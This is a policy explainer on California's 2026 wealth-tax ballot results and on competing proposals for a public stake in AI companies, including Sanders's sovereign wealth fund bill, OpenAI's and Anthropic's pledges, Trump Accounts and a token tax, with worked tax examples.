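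Kiernan reports that voters rejected Proposition 41 but approved Proposition 42. The Associated Press called that result on 13 November, when Proposition 42 had just over 51% of the vote with about 96% of ballots counted, according to The Jerusalem Post's *California voters pass ban on new personal property taxes*. The state is due to publish certified totals by 11 December, according to the California Secretary of State's *Election Results* (2026).

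Proposition 42 amends the state constitution to ban new state taxes on owning personal property, which includes shares, business interests, intellectual property and retirement accounts. The wording, reproduced in *Annotated Legal Text* by GrowSF, a San Francisco advocacy group, covers assets that people hold "directly or indirectly". Existing taxes and taxes on real estate can continue, and the state can still raise income tax rates. It is less clear whether the state could start taxing unrealized gains as income. Opponents would probably argue in court that such a tax was really a tax on ownership.

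This prevents the legislature from passing a wealth tax. Many leading Democrats had said they wanted the rich to pay more but disliked how the union had written its measure. *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections* (Yu, Hwang and Kuang, 2026) points out that these Democrats can no longer pass a better version by themselves. Voters could still remove the ban with another constitutional amendment, which needs a simple majority. The union would therefore have to persuade them in 2028 both to reverse their decision from two years earlier and to approve the tax.

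Proposition 42 also restricts retroactive taxes, including those based on a person's status before the tax takes effect. Proposition 40 was such a tax, because it depended on where a person lived on a date before it took effect. Unless a new measure also removed this restriction, billionaires could wait to see whether it passed and then move before it took effect.

By endorsing Proposition 42, Newsom went well beyond opposing the union's tax. The measure's ban also covers a wealth tax paid into the general fund, so his worry about wealth leaving the state explains the endorsement better than his complaint about earmarking. Still, he had told supporters of a state tax to seek a federal one instead, and he then helped block most ways of taxing wealth at the state level.

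### What the vote says about a federal tax

Proposition 42 binds only California. Congress can still pass Newsom's minimum tax or a federal wealth tax, and Californians did not vote on either in November.

Only some of their reasons for rejecting Proposition 40 would apply to a federal tax. The most prominent objection was that billionaires would move to another state, but they would still owe a federal tax there. Complaints about the health care earmark and the school funding rule were also specific to Proposition 40. But opponents of any wealth tax could warn that a tax on billionaires would spread to ordinary savings, and billionaires from across the country could pay for the advertising in a national campaign.

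*California's election featured a big showdown over taxes* (Walters, 2026) placed the results of Propositions 40 and 42 in a long tradition of resistance to higher taxes. Yet on the same ballot, voters approved the teachers' union's Proposition 3, which made existing tax rates on high incomes permanent. *Tax the rich — sometimes. California voters sent mixed signals with ballot measures* (LAist, 2026) emphasized this contrast. The vote gives some encouragement to Newsom, who talks about tax rates on income rather than a charge on wealth. The encouragement is limited because Proposition 3 extended existing rates, while a minimum tax that counted unrealized gains would be new and much easier to attack as a tax on savings.

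The result is discouraging for Sanders and Khanna but not decisive. A tax on about 250 people failed in a state more Democratic than the country as a whole. But it won 47% of the vote even though the Democratic governor opposed it and the opposing campaign had ten times as much money. A federal bill would need majorities in Congress rather than in a referendum, and the deciding senators would come from states far less friendly to the idea than California.

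## Other plans for a public share in AI companies

By the time Newsom published his essay, OpenAI, President Trump and Bernie Sanders had each suggested giving Americans a share of the AI industry. Their plans differ mainly in the size of the share and whether companies would have to give it up, and only Sanders has written his into a bill.

### Sanders's tax, paid in shares

Sanders introduced the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act in the U.S. Senate on 18 June 2026, eight days before Newsom's essay. It would require companies with more than $200 million a year in AI revenue to give half of their stock to a national fund. Sanders describes this as a one-time 50% tax paid in shares.

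He argues that AI is a public resource. Developers trained their models on books, songs, journalism, computer code and conversations that millions of people produced, usually without asking or paying them. He therefore thinks the public should share in the wealth, as Alaskans share in their state's oil revenue. Alaska's oil fund has paid residents a yearly dividend for decades, most recently $1,000 in 2025.

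Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects to the comparison because Alaska and Norway built their funds from resources that their governments already owned or controlled, according to Leddy in *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*. Sanders's argument is strongest for developers that trained models on other people's work, but the tax would also cover companies that make chips for data centers.

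Sanders' second aim is to give the public enough control to slow AI down, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. He told reporters he would go further than OpenAI's Sam Altman by giving people "the ability to stand up and say no", as Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reported.

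#### How a company would pay

A company would pay the tax by issuing new shares. If it had 100 million shares, it would create another 100 million for the fund, which would then own half the company. The company would spend no cash, but each old share would represent half as much of the business. A founder who owned 20% would drop to 10%. Employees and pension funds that held the stock would also have their stakes halved, so the cost would not fall only on billionaires.

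"One-time" is slightly misleading, because the company would owe the fund more shares whenever it issued any to someone else. Suppose the same company later gives 10 million shares to its staff:

| Owner | Before the tax | After the tax | After the staff shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing shareholders | 100 million (100%) | 100 million (50%) | 100 million (45.5%) |
| Staff receiving new shares | None | None | 10 million (4.5%) |
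| National fund | None | 100 million (50%) | 110 million (50%) |

Without the matching 10 million shares, the fund's stake would fall to 47.6%. It would fall further with each new issue of shares, which technology companies often use as part of employees' pay.

The fund would also receive half of each class of share, including the shares with extra votes that founders use to keep control of some companies. With exactly half of the votes, the fund could block any shareholder proposal that needed a majority, but it could not pass one alone.

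#### Which companies would owe the tax

The definition of an AI company is broad, covering businesses that run AI data centers, make chips or networking equipment for them, or build advanced robots. It also covers any company that develops, distributes or sells a model trained with at least 10^25 computing operations, a level that leading models have exceeded for several years.

Sanders estimates the fund would be worth $7 trillion, which implies that the companies are together worth about $14 trillion. *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) gives OpenAI's value as $850 billion, so half of OpenAI would supply only about 6% of the fund. Most of the rest would probably have to come from chipmakers and the largest cloud companies, so a tax on AI developers alone would produce a much smaller fund.

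The tax in Sanders's bill has no phase-in. A company with $199 million in AI revenue would owe nothing, while one with $201 million would owe half of its stock. A growing company would therefore have a strong reason to keep its AI revenue just below the threshold. Proposition 40 smooths out a similar jump at $1 billion of net worth.

Many of the companies that would owe the tax also have other businesses. Sanders would give them 90 days to separate the AI business, so that the public received shares only in that business. After the split, the AI company could not share directors with, lend to or form a joint venture with a company outside the industry. No company with other lines of business could hold it. Read literally, that rule might force software and cloud companies to give up their investments in AI developers. Large corporate separations often take a year or more, but the tax would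 be due at the 90-day deadline even if the company had not finished.

Sanders also tried to stop companies from avoiding the tax. A company that moved its headquarters abroad would generally still owe it if its managers and a significant part of its business stayed in the United States. A company that handed over too few shares could owe 60% of its stock.

#### The commission and the payments

A seven-member commission inside the Treasury would manage the fund. The president would appoint the members from lists drawn up by Senate and House leaders, and the Senate would confirm them. No more than four could belong to one party. One seat would go to a representative of labor, and others to people with experience in fund management, AI, privacy and national security. Members could not own a stake in a covered AI company or have worked for one in the previous two years.

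The commission would vote the fund's shares and place as many representatives on each company's board as those shares allowed. Its goals would include worker welfare, public safety, environmental sustainability and the fund's solvency.

Each year, the fund could pay out 5% of its average market value, minus its running costs. On $7 trillion, that is $350 billion, or slightly more than $1,000 for each of about 340 million Americans. Sanders uses this figure to show what the fund could do at the start. Checks of that size would leave almost nothing for health care, education and housing, which he also wants the fund to support, but he expects it to cover those as AI companies grow.

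The bill authorizes Congress to spend the money, but lawmakers would still have to pass an appropriation and decide how much went to individuals before any checks were sent. The payments would also depend on the fund having cash. Roll Call reported that the fund could not sell its stock, but the U.S. Senate text bars only payouts that would require a sale. Sanders told reporters that the money would come from the companies' dividends, and he acknowledged that many AI firms are not yet profitable.

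His office also says that AI companies, rather than the government, would bear the losses if their value fell. The government would have paid nothing for the shares, but the fund would bear half of any fall in the companies' value, and payments to the public would shrink as a result.

Sanders is the only sponsor of the bill, S.4825, which has been in the Senate Finance Committee since the day he introduced it, according to BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026). Roll Call judged it unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, Sanders would have to reintroduce it.

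### OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund

In a paper on 6 April 2026, OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a stake in growth driven by AI, including people who own no investments. Bloomberg Government covered the paper that day in *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026). Sanders cites the proposal in his bill as evidence that the industry supports him.

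The two funds would work differently. OpenAI suggests that policymakers and AI companies work out together how to provide its fund's first money or assets, and it does not propose a tax on stock or name a percentage of any company. The fund could then invest in a diversified mix of AI companies and the many other firms that adopt AI, according to the passage quoted in Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*.

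A fund's choice of investments affects which gains the public would share. If an employer replaced a $70,000 office worker with $10,000 of software, a fund that held only AI companies would share in the developer's profit but not in whatever savings the employer kept. A diversified fund could hold shares in both the developer and the employer. It would also lose less if AI stocks fell, though it would gain less if AI developers ended up with most of the profits.

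A diversified fund would give the public much less influence over AI. Even a very large one might own only a small percentage of each company, and OpenAI describes the fund in terms of investment returns, not votes. This suits OpenAI, which would keep control of its business, and anyone who wants the public to get the money without the government directing the technology.

OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) presents its ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory". By 9 June, OpenAI had received more than 400 responses and was reviewing applicants for research grants of up to $100,000. The company has an interest in the result of this consultation, which commits it to very little.

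The Financial Times reported on 2 July that OpenAI had discussed giving the U.S. government a 5% stake, according to Reuters' *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026). If OpenAI is valued at $850 billion, that stake would be worth $42.5 billion, or about $125 per American. Sanders's plan would take 50% of the company. No transfer appears to have followed the report.

### The Trump administration's search for a stake

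Trump's interest in public ownership predates the debate about AI. In February 2025 he signed an executive order calling for a national sovereign wealth fund, which he said would ease the tax burden on families and small businesses. His administration has since taken stakes in Intel and IBM, as Stan notes. But the government still has no formal fund, and DeHaven, quoted by Leddy, cautions that an executive order cannot create one.

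On 5 June 2026, Trump applied the idea to AI. He told reporters that the public could become partners in the companies and said, "It would be a beautiful thing" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). He planned to meet AI companies soon to discuss it. Stan pointed out the next day that no legal mechanism existed. Later that month, Trump was still promoting a stake and said it would make Americans rich (Hale, 2026, *'It would make 'em rich'*).

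Vice President JD Vance has said he prefers "pre-distribution", which means spreading ownership before the profits come in so that the government has less need to tax and redistribute them later. Newsom makes a similar case for ownership over charity, so this is one of the few ideas in the AI debate that both men could campaign on.

Trump's advisers reportedly disagree about who should hold the shares. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favors a sovereign wealth fund. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent prefers Trump Accounts, which Congress created in 2025 as tax-advantaged investment accounts for children. If a company gave up 5% of its stock, Lutnick's approach would have the government hold the shares and decide what to do with the income, while Bessent's would divide the shares among millions of separate accounts.

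Bessent's option has a practical advantage because the accounts already exist in law. The White House said in October that nearly 70 million children had one, more than 60 million of them through automatic enrollment. U.S. citizens born from 2025 through 2028 can receive $1,000 from the government. The accounts resemble the California children's savings accounts that Newsom praised in May, but are national.

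#### Gifts of stock

In September the Treasury issued temporary rules that allowed donors to put company stock into Trump Accounts. This is the administration's clearest step since June toward spreading ownership, though the rules do not require any company to contribute. Families generally cannot sell the donated shares for five years or until the account's childhood period ends, whichever comes first (Lin, 2026, *Elon Musk vows SpaceX share for 'all kids in America every year'*).

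The largest pledge has come from Elon Musk and his rocket company SpaceX, which also owns the AI developer xAI. In October Musk promised every American child one SpaceX share. On 25 November he raised the promise to two, one from the company and one from his own holdings. At that day's closing price of $127.44, two shares were worth about $255. Berkowitz (2026), in *Musk makes $18 billion SpaceX stock pledge for every kid in America*, put the total at $18.35 billion for all 72 million minors in the country.

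The final amount could be far lower. SpaceX (2026) promised a share to each "currently active" account, and Lin reports that the company has not said whether accounts that parents have not yet claimed will qualify. If only about 10 million accounts qualified, the gift would be worth roughly $2.5 billion. SpaceX plans to transfer its shares in December, and Musk will add his in June 2027, when he can sell or give away his stock.

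Even at full size, the two gifts would amount to about 1% of SpaceX. The company's half consists of new shares with one vote each, which would reduce other holders' voting power by about 0.1%. Musk would still control roughly 82% of the votes. Adults, including workers who had lost jobs to AI, would receive nothing. Musk says he will donate another share to every child each year, but he has not explained how. Because the gifts are voluntary, children would have no claim to future ones.

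Other donors have made different kinds of gifts. Gwynne Shotwell, SpaceX's president, pledged one share each to more than 2 million children, beginning with those aged 11 to 17 in lower-income areas. Michael Dell, founder of the computer maker Dell, and his wife Susan had earlier committed $6.25 billion in cash gifts of $250 each. The Dells' gift is several times the total paid in by friends and family, which had passed $1 billion by the end of November, according to *Trump Accounts explained* (Revell, 2026).

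In October, Anthropic committed a 5% stake to a "public benefit fund", according to The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026). Musk urged the company to give the shares to the public, and it did not respond when asked whether it would, according to *Anthropic silent on whether it will distribute shares to Americans* (Sorace, Nitzberg and Kazin, 2026). The fund may deal partly with the labor market. A fund that spends money for the public's benefit could help displaced workers sooner than children's accounts would, but it would not make anyone a shareholder. Separately, Bessent said in an interview that one of Anthropic's founders will make a large gift to Trump Accounts, according to Reuters' *Anthropic founder to make large gift to Trump accounts, Bessent says* (2026).

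Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has also supported compulsory measures. In a June essay quoted by Roll Call, he wrote that a large and permanent fall in the demand for labor would probably require long-term income support. He suggested that taxes on the relevant companies or on capital gains could pay for it, and named universal capital accounts as another possibility.

### Steyer's tax on tokens

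Tom Steyer, the former candidate for governor, proposed a California fund paid for by a tax on AI tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process. A token is on average a little less than an English word, and developers usually bill business customers by the number of tokens used.

Steyer would therefore tax the use of AI rather than its ownership. At an illustrative rate of 10 cents per million tokens, a company that processed a quadrillion tokens in a year would owe $100 million. The state would receive cash, which it could invest as it chose, and would not have to value private companies or persuade them to give up shares. It would also collect money from developers that made no profit.

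A count of tokens is a poor measure of value, since a model may use as many tokens on a joke as on a legal contract. A flat tax per token would fall most heavily on the cheapest models, and developers could pass it on to customers. California would also need a rule for which tokens to tax, since a data center in one state can serve users in another.

Proposition 42 bans new state taxes on owning personal property. It would probably not prevent a token tax, because that tax falls on use. California might therefore still be able to pay for a fund with a token tax, even though voters have barred a state wealth tax.

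### How the plans compare with Newsom's

The voluntary offers so far are small. Anthropic committed 5%, OpenAI reportedly discussed 5%, and the SpaceX gifts come to about 1%. Sanders's plan reaches 50% only through a tax. Newsom's word "major" suggests a larger stake than companies have been willing to give, so he would probably need either a law forcing them to give up shares or a great deal of public money to buy them.

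Newsom also has to choose whether his fund is mainly meant to share AI profits with Americans or to give the public influence over how companies use AI, two purposes that Sanders combines. A diversified fund like OpenAI's could share the profits without any control over AI companies. To give the public influence, the fund would need votes in those companies, which would move the plan much closer to Sanders's.

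| Plan | Source of the shares | Size of the stake | Voting rights | Use of the returns | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsom's public equity fund | Not specified | "Major" | Not specified | Help for displaced workers, possibly wider programs | Essay, no bill |
| Sanders's AI fund | New shares that companies issue as a tax | 50% of each company | Full votes and board seats | Up to 5% a year for checks and social programs | Senate bill in committee |
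| OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund | Investments from a seed that companies and policymakers would agree on | No figure | Not specified | A direct share for every citizen | Company proposal |
| Trump administration's public stake | Talks with companies | No official figure; 5% reportedly discussed with OpenAI | Not specified | Depends on whether a fund or individuals hold the shares | No federal fund exists |
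| SpaceX and Musk gifts to Trump Accounts | New company shares and Musk's own | About 1% of SpaceX | One vote for each new company share | Savings for individual children | Voluntary gifts under existing law |
| Anthropic's public benefit fund | Anthropic | 5% of Anthropic | Not specified | Public benefit, possibly including the labor market | Voluntary commitment |
| Steyer's California fund | Investments bought with a tax on tokens | Depends on revenue | Depends on what the fund buys | Benefits for Californians | Proposal, not enacted |

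## The case against both the tax and the fund

Many conservatives, libertarians and business figures oppose both a new tax on the very rich and a public stake in AI companies. They think that markets and ordinary taxes already spread the gains from new technology, and that Newsom's two ideas would shrink those gains. Few of them were replying to Newsom, perhaps because he gave so little detail. Their fullest arguments concern the federal wealth tax that Sanders and Khanna want, the stakes in AI companies that Sanders and Trump want, or Proposition 40.

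### The replies to Newsom

Most direct replies were short posts on social media. Elon Musk compared Newsom to the cartoon character Butt-Head, and Newsom answered that he would tax trillionaires even more. David Sacks, the former White House AI and crypto czar, called Newsom "DSA-adjacent", meaning close to the Democratic Socialists of America. Anthony Scaramucci, a financier who was briefly Trump's communications director, thought that the plan would hurt Democrats in 2028 and that there were "more market based ways" to address inequality, according to Benzinga's *Elon Musk Mocks Gavin Newsom's Billionaire Tax Plan With Brutal Meme* (2026).

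Sacks comes closest to rejecting both parts in his own words. Three weeks before Newsom's essay, he responded to Sanders' proposal by warning that public ownership of AI companies would speed up a "corporate-government fusion", as Ma (2026) reported in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*. He feared that a government with its own AI would use it to watch people and enforce political conformity.

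The longest reply to Newsom was a Wall Street Journal column by Jonathan Turley, a law professor at George Washington University, titled *No, The Framers Would Have Hated the Billionaire Tax* (Turley, 2026). Turley disputes Newsom's appeal to America's founders, saying they feared concentrated political power but did not object to concentrated wealth. He also calls a federal wealth tax unconstitutional. Congress can tax income freely, but it has to divide a "direct" tax among the states by population, so a state with few billionaires would need a far higher rate than California. This objection applies if Newsom's plan is a wealth tax, as Turley reads it. If the plan is a minimum tax on income, the legal question is whether unrealized gains count as income, which the Supreme Court left open in 2024.

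Turley also predicts that Congress would gradually lower the threshold until the tax reached ordinary homeowners. The federal minimum tax, which he does not cite, is a good precedent. Congress created it in 1969 after the Treasury reported that 155 people with high incomes had paid no income tax. Lawmakers did not index it to inflation for decades, and by 2017 its successor, the alternative minimum tax, reached about 5 million households. Congress could index Newsom's threshold from the start, and $100 million is far more than the value of a family home. Any claim about whether later lawmakers would keep the threshold there is a political forecast.

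The Daily Wire's *Socialists Win in NYC and California* mocked Newsom for treating a billionaire tax as terrible for California but great for the country. His argument that wealth can easily leave a state resolves the apparent contradiction, if few billionaires would give up their citizenship to escape a federal tax.

### Arguments against the tax

Opposing Proposition 40 did not necessarily mean opposing Newsom's federal tax and fund. The Sacramento Bee's *Khanna Lays Into Gavin Newsom’s Tax Proposal, Setting Up 2028 Battle Lines* (2026) lists among the measure's opponents the California Teachers Association, which was campaigning for permanent higher rates on top incomes. Others opposed state taxes but did not address a federal one. In *California’s Tax Showdown*, Delfin (2026) quotes David Kline of the California Taxpayers Association, who complained that high taxes had driven employers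 out of the state but discussed only the state and local ballot.

One argument that does apply to a federal tax is that the rich already pay most of the taxes. The Tax Policy Center's *AI Wealth, Family Credits, And Billionaire Taxes* estimates that the top fifth of households will report 55% of income in 2026 and pay 68% of all federal taxes. The average rate rises from 4.6% in the bottom fifth to 25.3% in the top fifth. The center, a research group, was not arguing against Newsom, but opponents of higher taxes on the rich often cite such figures.

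The top fifth includes tens of millions of people, among them engineers and couples with two good salaries, while Newsom's tax targets a group thousands of times smaller. To extend the argument to billionaires, opponents have to assume that reported income fairly measures what a person can afford to pay. Supporters of the tax disagree because reported income leaves out unrealized gains. Researchers can study what the very richest pay under a broader measure, but which measure is fair is a value judgment.

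#### Founders who would have to sell

In *Californians Deserve Better Than Economic Fairy Tales* (February 2026), Bloomberg's editorial board objected to Proposition 40's "punitive valuation methods" and warned that founders might have to sell shares. California Insider's *California Billionaires Tax Raises Hard Questions of Fairness, Constitutionality* added that billionaires would have to sell assets and pay income tax on the sale before paying the wealth tax.

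A federal minimum tax that counted unrealized gains could force sales too. Suppose a founder owns 20% of a company whose value doubles from $10 billion to $20 billion. A 25% tax on her $2 billion gain comes to $500 million. If she has no other money, she must sell an eighth of her shares, which cuts her stake to 17.5%. If the company then falls back to $10 billion, her remaining shares are worth $1.75 billion, $250 million less than before its value doubled. If the company is private, she also has to find a buyer, and she and the tax authorities could disagree in good faith by billions about its value.

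California Insider's point about paying twice is weaker here, because the federal tax on the sale would normally count toward the minimum. The rest of the objection assumes that Congress would demand cash every year and give nothing back after a loss. Congress could instead let owners of private companies pay later with interest, much as Proposition 40 would have done, and credit losses against earlier gains. A reader of Outside the Beltway answered the valuation objection by noting that banks value these assets when they lend against them. That argument works for listed shares, which already have a market price, but less well for a startup that no bank has lent against.

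#### Lower returns and weaker investment

Introducing Nicastro's *California Billionaires Are Leaving the State in Response to Proposed Wealth Tax* (2026), the Pinpoint Policy Institute urged California to reward entrepreneurs and grow the economy instead of redistributing wealth. The institute was discussing the state tax, but its concern about incentives applies at least as much to an annual federal tax.

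If an investor puts $10 million into shares that grow by 8% a year for twenty years and pays a 25% tax when she sells, she keeps about $37.5 million. If she instead pays 25% of her gain each year, she keeps about $32.1 million. Her return after tax falls from 6.8% a year to 6%. Opponents expect the lower return to lead people to invest less or avoid risky companies.

Two empirical questions are how strongly investors would react and how much of the money behind new companies comes from people the tax would cover. In the essay, Newsom answers that "trickle-down economics" has had nearly fifty years to work and that record corporate profits went into share buybacks and executive pay. He makes that point to defend higher corporate taxes, and it has little bearing on whether founders would start fewer companies.

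The Stanford economist Joshua Rauh and his coauthor Benjamin Jaros argue against Proposition 40 in *It Failed in France. It Would Be a Disaster in California* (2026). They write that twelve industrialized countries had a wealth tax in 1990 and nine had repealed theirs by 2025, and that the taxes were hard to run, drove wealthy people away and raised far less than governments had promised. This history counts against Newsom's plan only if an American minimum tax would behave like a European wealth tax. Defenders of a federal tax reply that the European taxes generally started at much smaller fortunes, and that an American could not escape the tax by moving abroad the way a French millionaire could by moving to Belgium.

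#### Spending as the real problem

Some opponents think governments short of money should spend less. Hot Air's *Gavin Newsom Comes Out Against California Wealth Tax* (2025) quotes a Wall Street Journal editorial on California's projected $18 billion deficit. The state's analyst traced the deficit to spending that grows faster than revenue, even during a stock market boom. Bloomberg Opinion (2026) told California's legislators to scrap the billionaire tax and control spending, because a shrinking number of rich people could not keep paying for the state's obligations.

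Neither was discussing the federal government, but it ran a deficit of about $1.8 trillion in fiscal 2025, and Newsom wants to spend the new revenue on social programs. An opponent could fairly predict that the deficit would remain after the tax passed. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Suzanne Jimenez, chief of staff of the union behind Proposition 40, called the state tax a response to "a crisis created by Congress". Budget figures can show whether new revenue reduces deficits or pays for new programs, but not how much a government should provide.

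### Arguments against the fund

The detailed criticism of public stakes in AI was aimed at Trump, Sanders and OpenAI. In June, at least a dozen Republican offices in Congress opposed Trump's version, according to NOTUS's *Senate Republicans Break With Trump On His AI Equity Idea*. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the committee responsible for technology, did not think the federal government should own any equity in private companies. Josh Hawley of Missouri, who favors stricter AI regulation, feared Trump's plan would combine "the worst of the big bureaucrats with the Big Tech monopolist". But Bernie Moreno of Ohio called Trump's deal for the government to take a tenth of Intel "brilliant" and wanted more details before judging the AI plan.

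These critics would presumably oppose Newsom's fund too. The Nation (2026) wrote in July that he had "embraced a version" of Sanders's idea. But Newsom has not said that companies would have to give up shares, and some of the objections apply only if companies must do so.

#### Taxes as the public's existing share

Allison Schrager, an economist at the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, argued in July that the government "already gets upside from AI companies" by taxing them. Her column in Jewish World Review was about plans for public ownership like Vance's.

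The arithmetic behind this argument is strong. When a company makes $100 of taxable profit, the federal government takes $21. If the company pays the other $79 to shareholders who owe the top rate on dividends, the government collects nearly $19 more. The corporate tax alone works much like a 21% nonvoting stake, and returning the rate to 35%, as Newsom proposes, would be like enlarging that stake by two-thirds.

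Corporate tax also covers every profitable company. If an employer saves $60,000 by replacing an office worker with software and keeps the savings as profit, it owes $12,600 more in tax, whether or not it counts as an AI company. A fund, by contrast, gains only if it holds the right shares. *Free Exchange*, The Economist's economics column, says a big advantage of taxation is that governments don't have to guess which companies will benefit most from AI. Huddleston and DeHaven (2026), in *Government Ownership Isn’t the Answer to AI Anxiety*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, point out that journalists once treated MySpace and Yahoo as unbeatable.

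The argument depends on the tax system capturing the profits, and supporters of public ownership doubt that it does. Avi-Yonah (2026), in *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?*, proposes collecting tax in shares so that a company can no longer report large profits to investors and none to the tax authorities. He notes that the economist Dean Baker has suggested replacing the corporate tax with public shareholdings. *Free Exchange* also concedes that owning shares would get around the problem of companies shifting profits to low-tax countries.

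A company's share price reflects profits that investors expect decades from now, but the government collects corporate tax only once the company makes a profit. Sanders, in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, calls stock "far more valuable" than a tax on profits. OpenAI, for example, has been losing money and so would owe little or no corporate tax, yet 5% of it would be worth more than $40 billion.

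*The Sanders AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Is a Death Sentence*, from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, draws the opposite conclusion from those losses. It argues that the labs have no profits to share and that a tax on their gross receipts would take money they need for research. The second claim misdescribes the bill, under which the companies would pay in shares and keep their cash.

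Anyone who rejects both of Newsom's ideas also has to believe that existing taxes would still bring in enough after a large shift from wages to profits. The Economist's *How to share the AI windfall* (2026) points out that rich countries raise most of their money from work and consumption, a model that may collapse if AI advances as fast as its boosters suggest. The security researcher Bruce Schneier accepts the argument from taxation and also wants higher taxes. In *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*, he calls taxation the standard way to share private rewards and points to proposals for taxes on data centers' energy use and on AI tokens.

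Some opponents add that people can own AI companies without the government's help. Michael Bloomberg, the billionaire former mayor of New York, wrote in July that Americans already benefited as customers of these companies and could buy shares once the companies went public, according to Fortune (2026). Reason's *Bernie Sanders' AI Wealth Fund Bill Shows That He Doesn't Understand AI* (2026) cites 11% growth in the average 401(k) retirement account in a year as evidence. Some of that growth came from new contributions and companies outside AI, and people without an account got none of it. Newsom's counterargument is that the richest 10% hold 93% of the stock market's value, a figure he gave in May.

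#### Favoritism and bailouts

The federal government regulates AI companies, buys from them and can sue them. DeHaven (2026), in *Trump Opened the Door for Sanders’s Sovereign Wealth Fund*, compares a government that also owns their shares to a referee with money on one of the teams. Huddleston and DeHaven write that a regulator might hesitate to enforce a rule that would lower a company's value, or a purchasing office might pick the company the government partly owns over a better newcomer.

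If the government owned part of every large AI company, it would have less reason to favor one over another but might want them all to compete less. American Action Forum's *AI: Brought to You by the Feds?* notes that antitrust law bars one person from sitting on the boards of two competitors. But different officials could sit on rival boards and still represent the same owner.

Some critics outside the right also fear favoritism. Latitude Media's *A government stake in AI means taking on the industry’s power problem* warns that a government with shares in AI companies would want data centers connected to the grid quickly and the cost spread across other customers. Schneier thinks Norway's dependence on its oil companies has held back its climate policy.

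All of this assumes that the officials who regulate the companies would care about the fund's value. Avi-Yonah answers by citing public funds that already own large amounts of stock in private companies, including Norway's fund and CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees. CalPERS is an imperfect comparison because it does not regulate the companies it invests in. The opponents' argument also has a weakness, because a government that collects 21% of profits in tax already gains when AI companies do well. However, that tax gives the government no reason to favor one company over another.

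R Street worries about bailouts. Lenders who expect the government to rescue a company it partly owns will watch the company's risks less closely, so its managers can take bigger risks. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored mortgage companies, stated on their debt that the United States did not guarantee it, but the government rescued them anyway. GeekWire replies that if companies donate their shares, the public loses nothing when a bubble bursts. That is true of the shares, but R Street is concerned about the money the government might then spend to save the companies.

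#### Investment that goes elsewhere

R Street also argues that taking equity would discourage investment and give China the lead in AI. Suppose an investor can put $100 million into a startup, with a one-in-ten chance that her stake becomes worth $2 billion and a nine-in-ten chance that she loses everything. Her expected payoff is $200 million. If the government will take half of every successful company, her expected payoff falls to the $100 million she put in, and she has no reason to take the risk. She might invest in another industry or another country instead.

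The example works only if the government takes shares without paying for them and investors expect it to do so again. A fund that bought shares at the market price would leave her payoff unchanged, and so would voluntary gifts that cost her nothing. If the fund were compulsory, the amount of investment that left would depend on the size of the stake the government took and on whether founders could avoid the rule by starting their companies abroad.

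Canada, the United Kingdom, South Korea and Saudi Arabia are among the countries that have begun planning funds focused on AI, according to a scholar of sovereign wealth funds writing in Fortune in July 2026. He describes such funds as a way to invest government savings. Investors would have little reason to flee such a fund, so these plans are a better precedent for a fund that buys its shares than for one that takes them.

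## What a minimum tax would reach and raise

Newsom's minimum tax could cost a billionaire hundreds of millions of dollars a year or nothing, depending on what Congress counted as income. The Supreme Court might strike down the version that would raise much more money.

### A founder with no taxable income

Suppose a founder owns $10 billion of shares in a listed company that she started with almost no money. Over a year the shares rise to $11 billion. She draws no salary, the company pays no dividend, and she sells no shares. To cover her spending, she borrows $100 million against the shares. By December she has spent the $100 million and is $900 million richer than in January, but her tax return shows almost no income.

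She can keep borrowing for life. Edward Fox, a law professor at the University of Michigan, said on a Tax Notes podcast that the problem is worst when borrowers keep rolling over their debt until they die. Suppose her shares grow by 8% a year for another twenty years, and she borrows $100 million each year at 5% interest, adding the interest to the debt. She would then have about $51 billion in shares and owe the bank about $3.6 billion.

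If she dies then, the step-up in basis lets her heirs sell $3.6 billion of the shares to repay the bank and owe no income tax on any of the growth during her lifetime. If she had sold everything the day before she died, she would have owed about $12 billion in tax at today's top rate of 23.8%.

But she borrowed against only a small part of her gain. If she had lived on a salary instead, the step-up would still have erased the tax on all $51 billion.

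The estate tax takes a much smaller share of billionaires' wealth than its top rate of 40%. *How Much Tax Do US Billionaires Pay?* (Balkir, Saez and colleagues, 2025) studied members of the Forbes 400, the magazine's list of the richest Americans. Those who died single paid about 7% of their wealth in estate tax. Their estates reported assets worth only 39% of what Forbes had estimated, and deductions, mainly for gifts to charity, removed more than half of that. Those who died married paid 0.8%, because a surviving spouse inherits tax-free.

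### What each kind of tax would collect

Here is what the founder would owe under five sets of rules, in the year her shares rise and in a following year when they stay flat and she borrows another $100 million:

| Tax | Shares rise from $10 billion to $11 billion | Shares stay at $11 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Current law | About zero | About zero |
| 25% minimum on realized income | About zero | About zero |
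| 25% minimum that counts unrealized gains | $250 million | About zero |
| 23.8% tax on the loan | $23.8 million | $23.8 million |
| 2% annual wealth tax | $218 million | $216 million |

The wealth tax comes to slightly less than 2% of $11 billion because she can subtract her debts. The tax on the loan depends on how much she borrows, so a billionaire who spends little could avoid nearly all of it.

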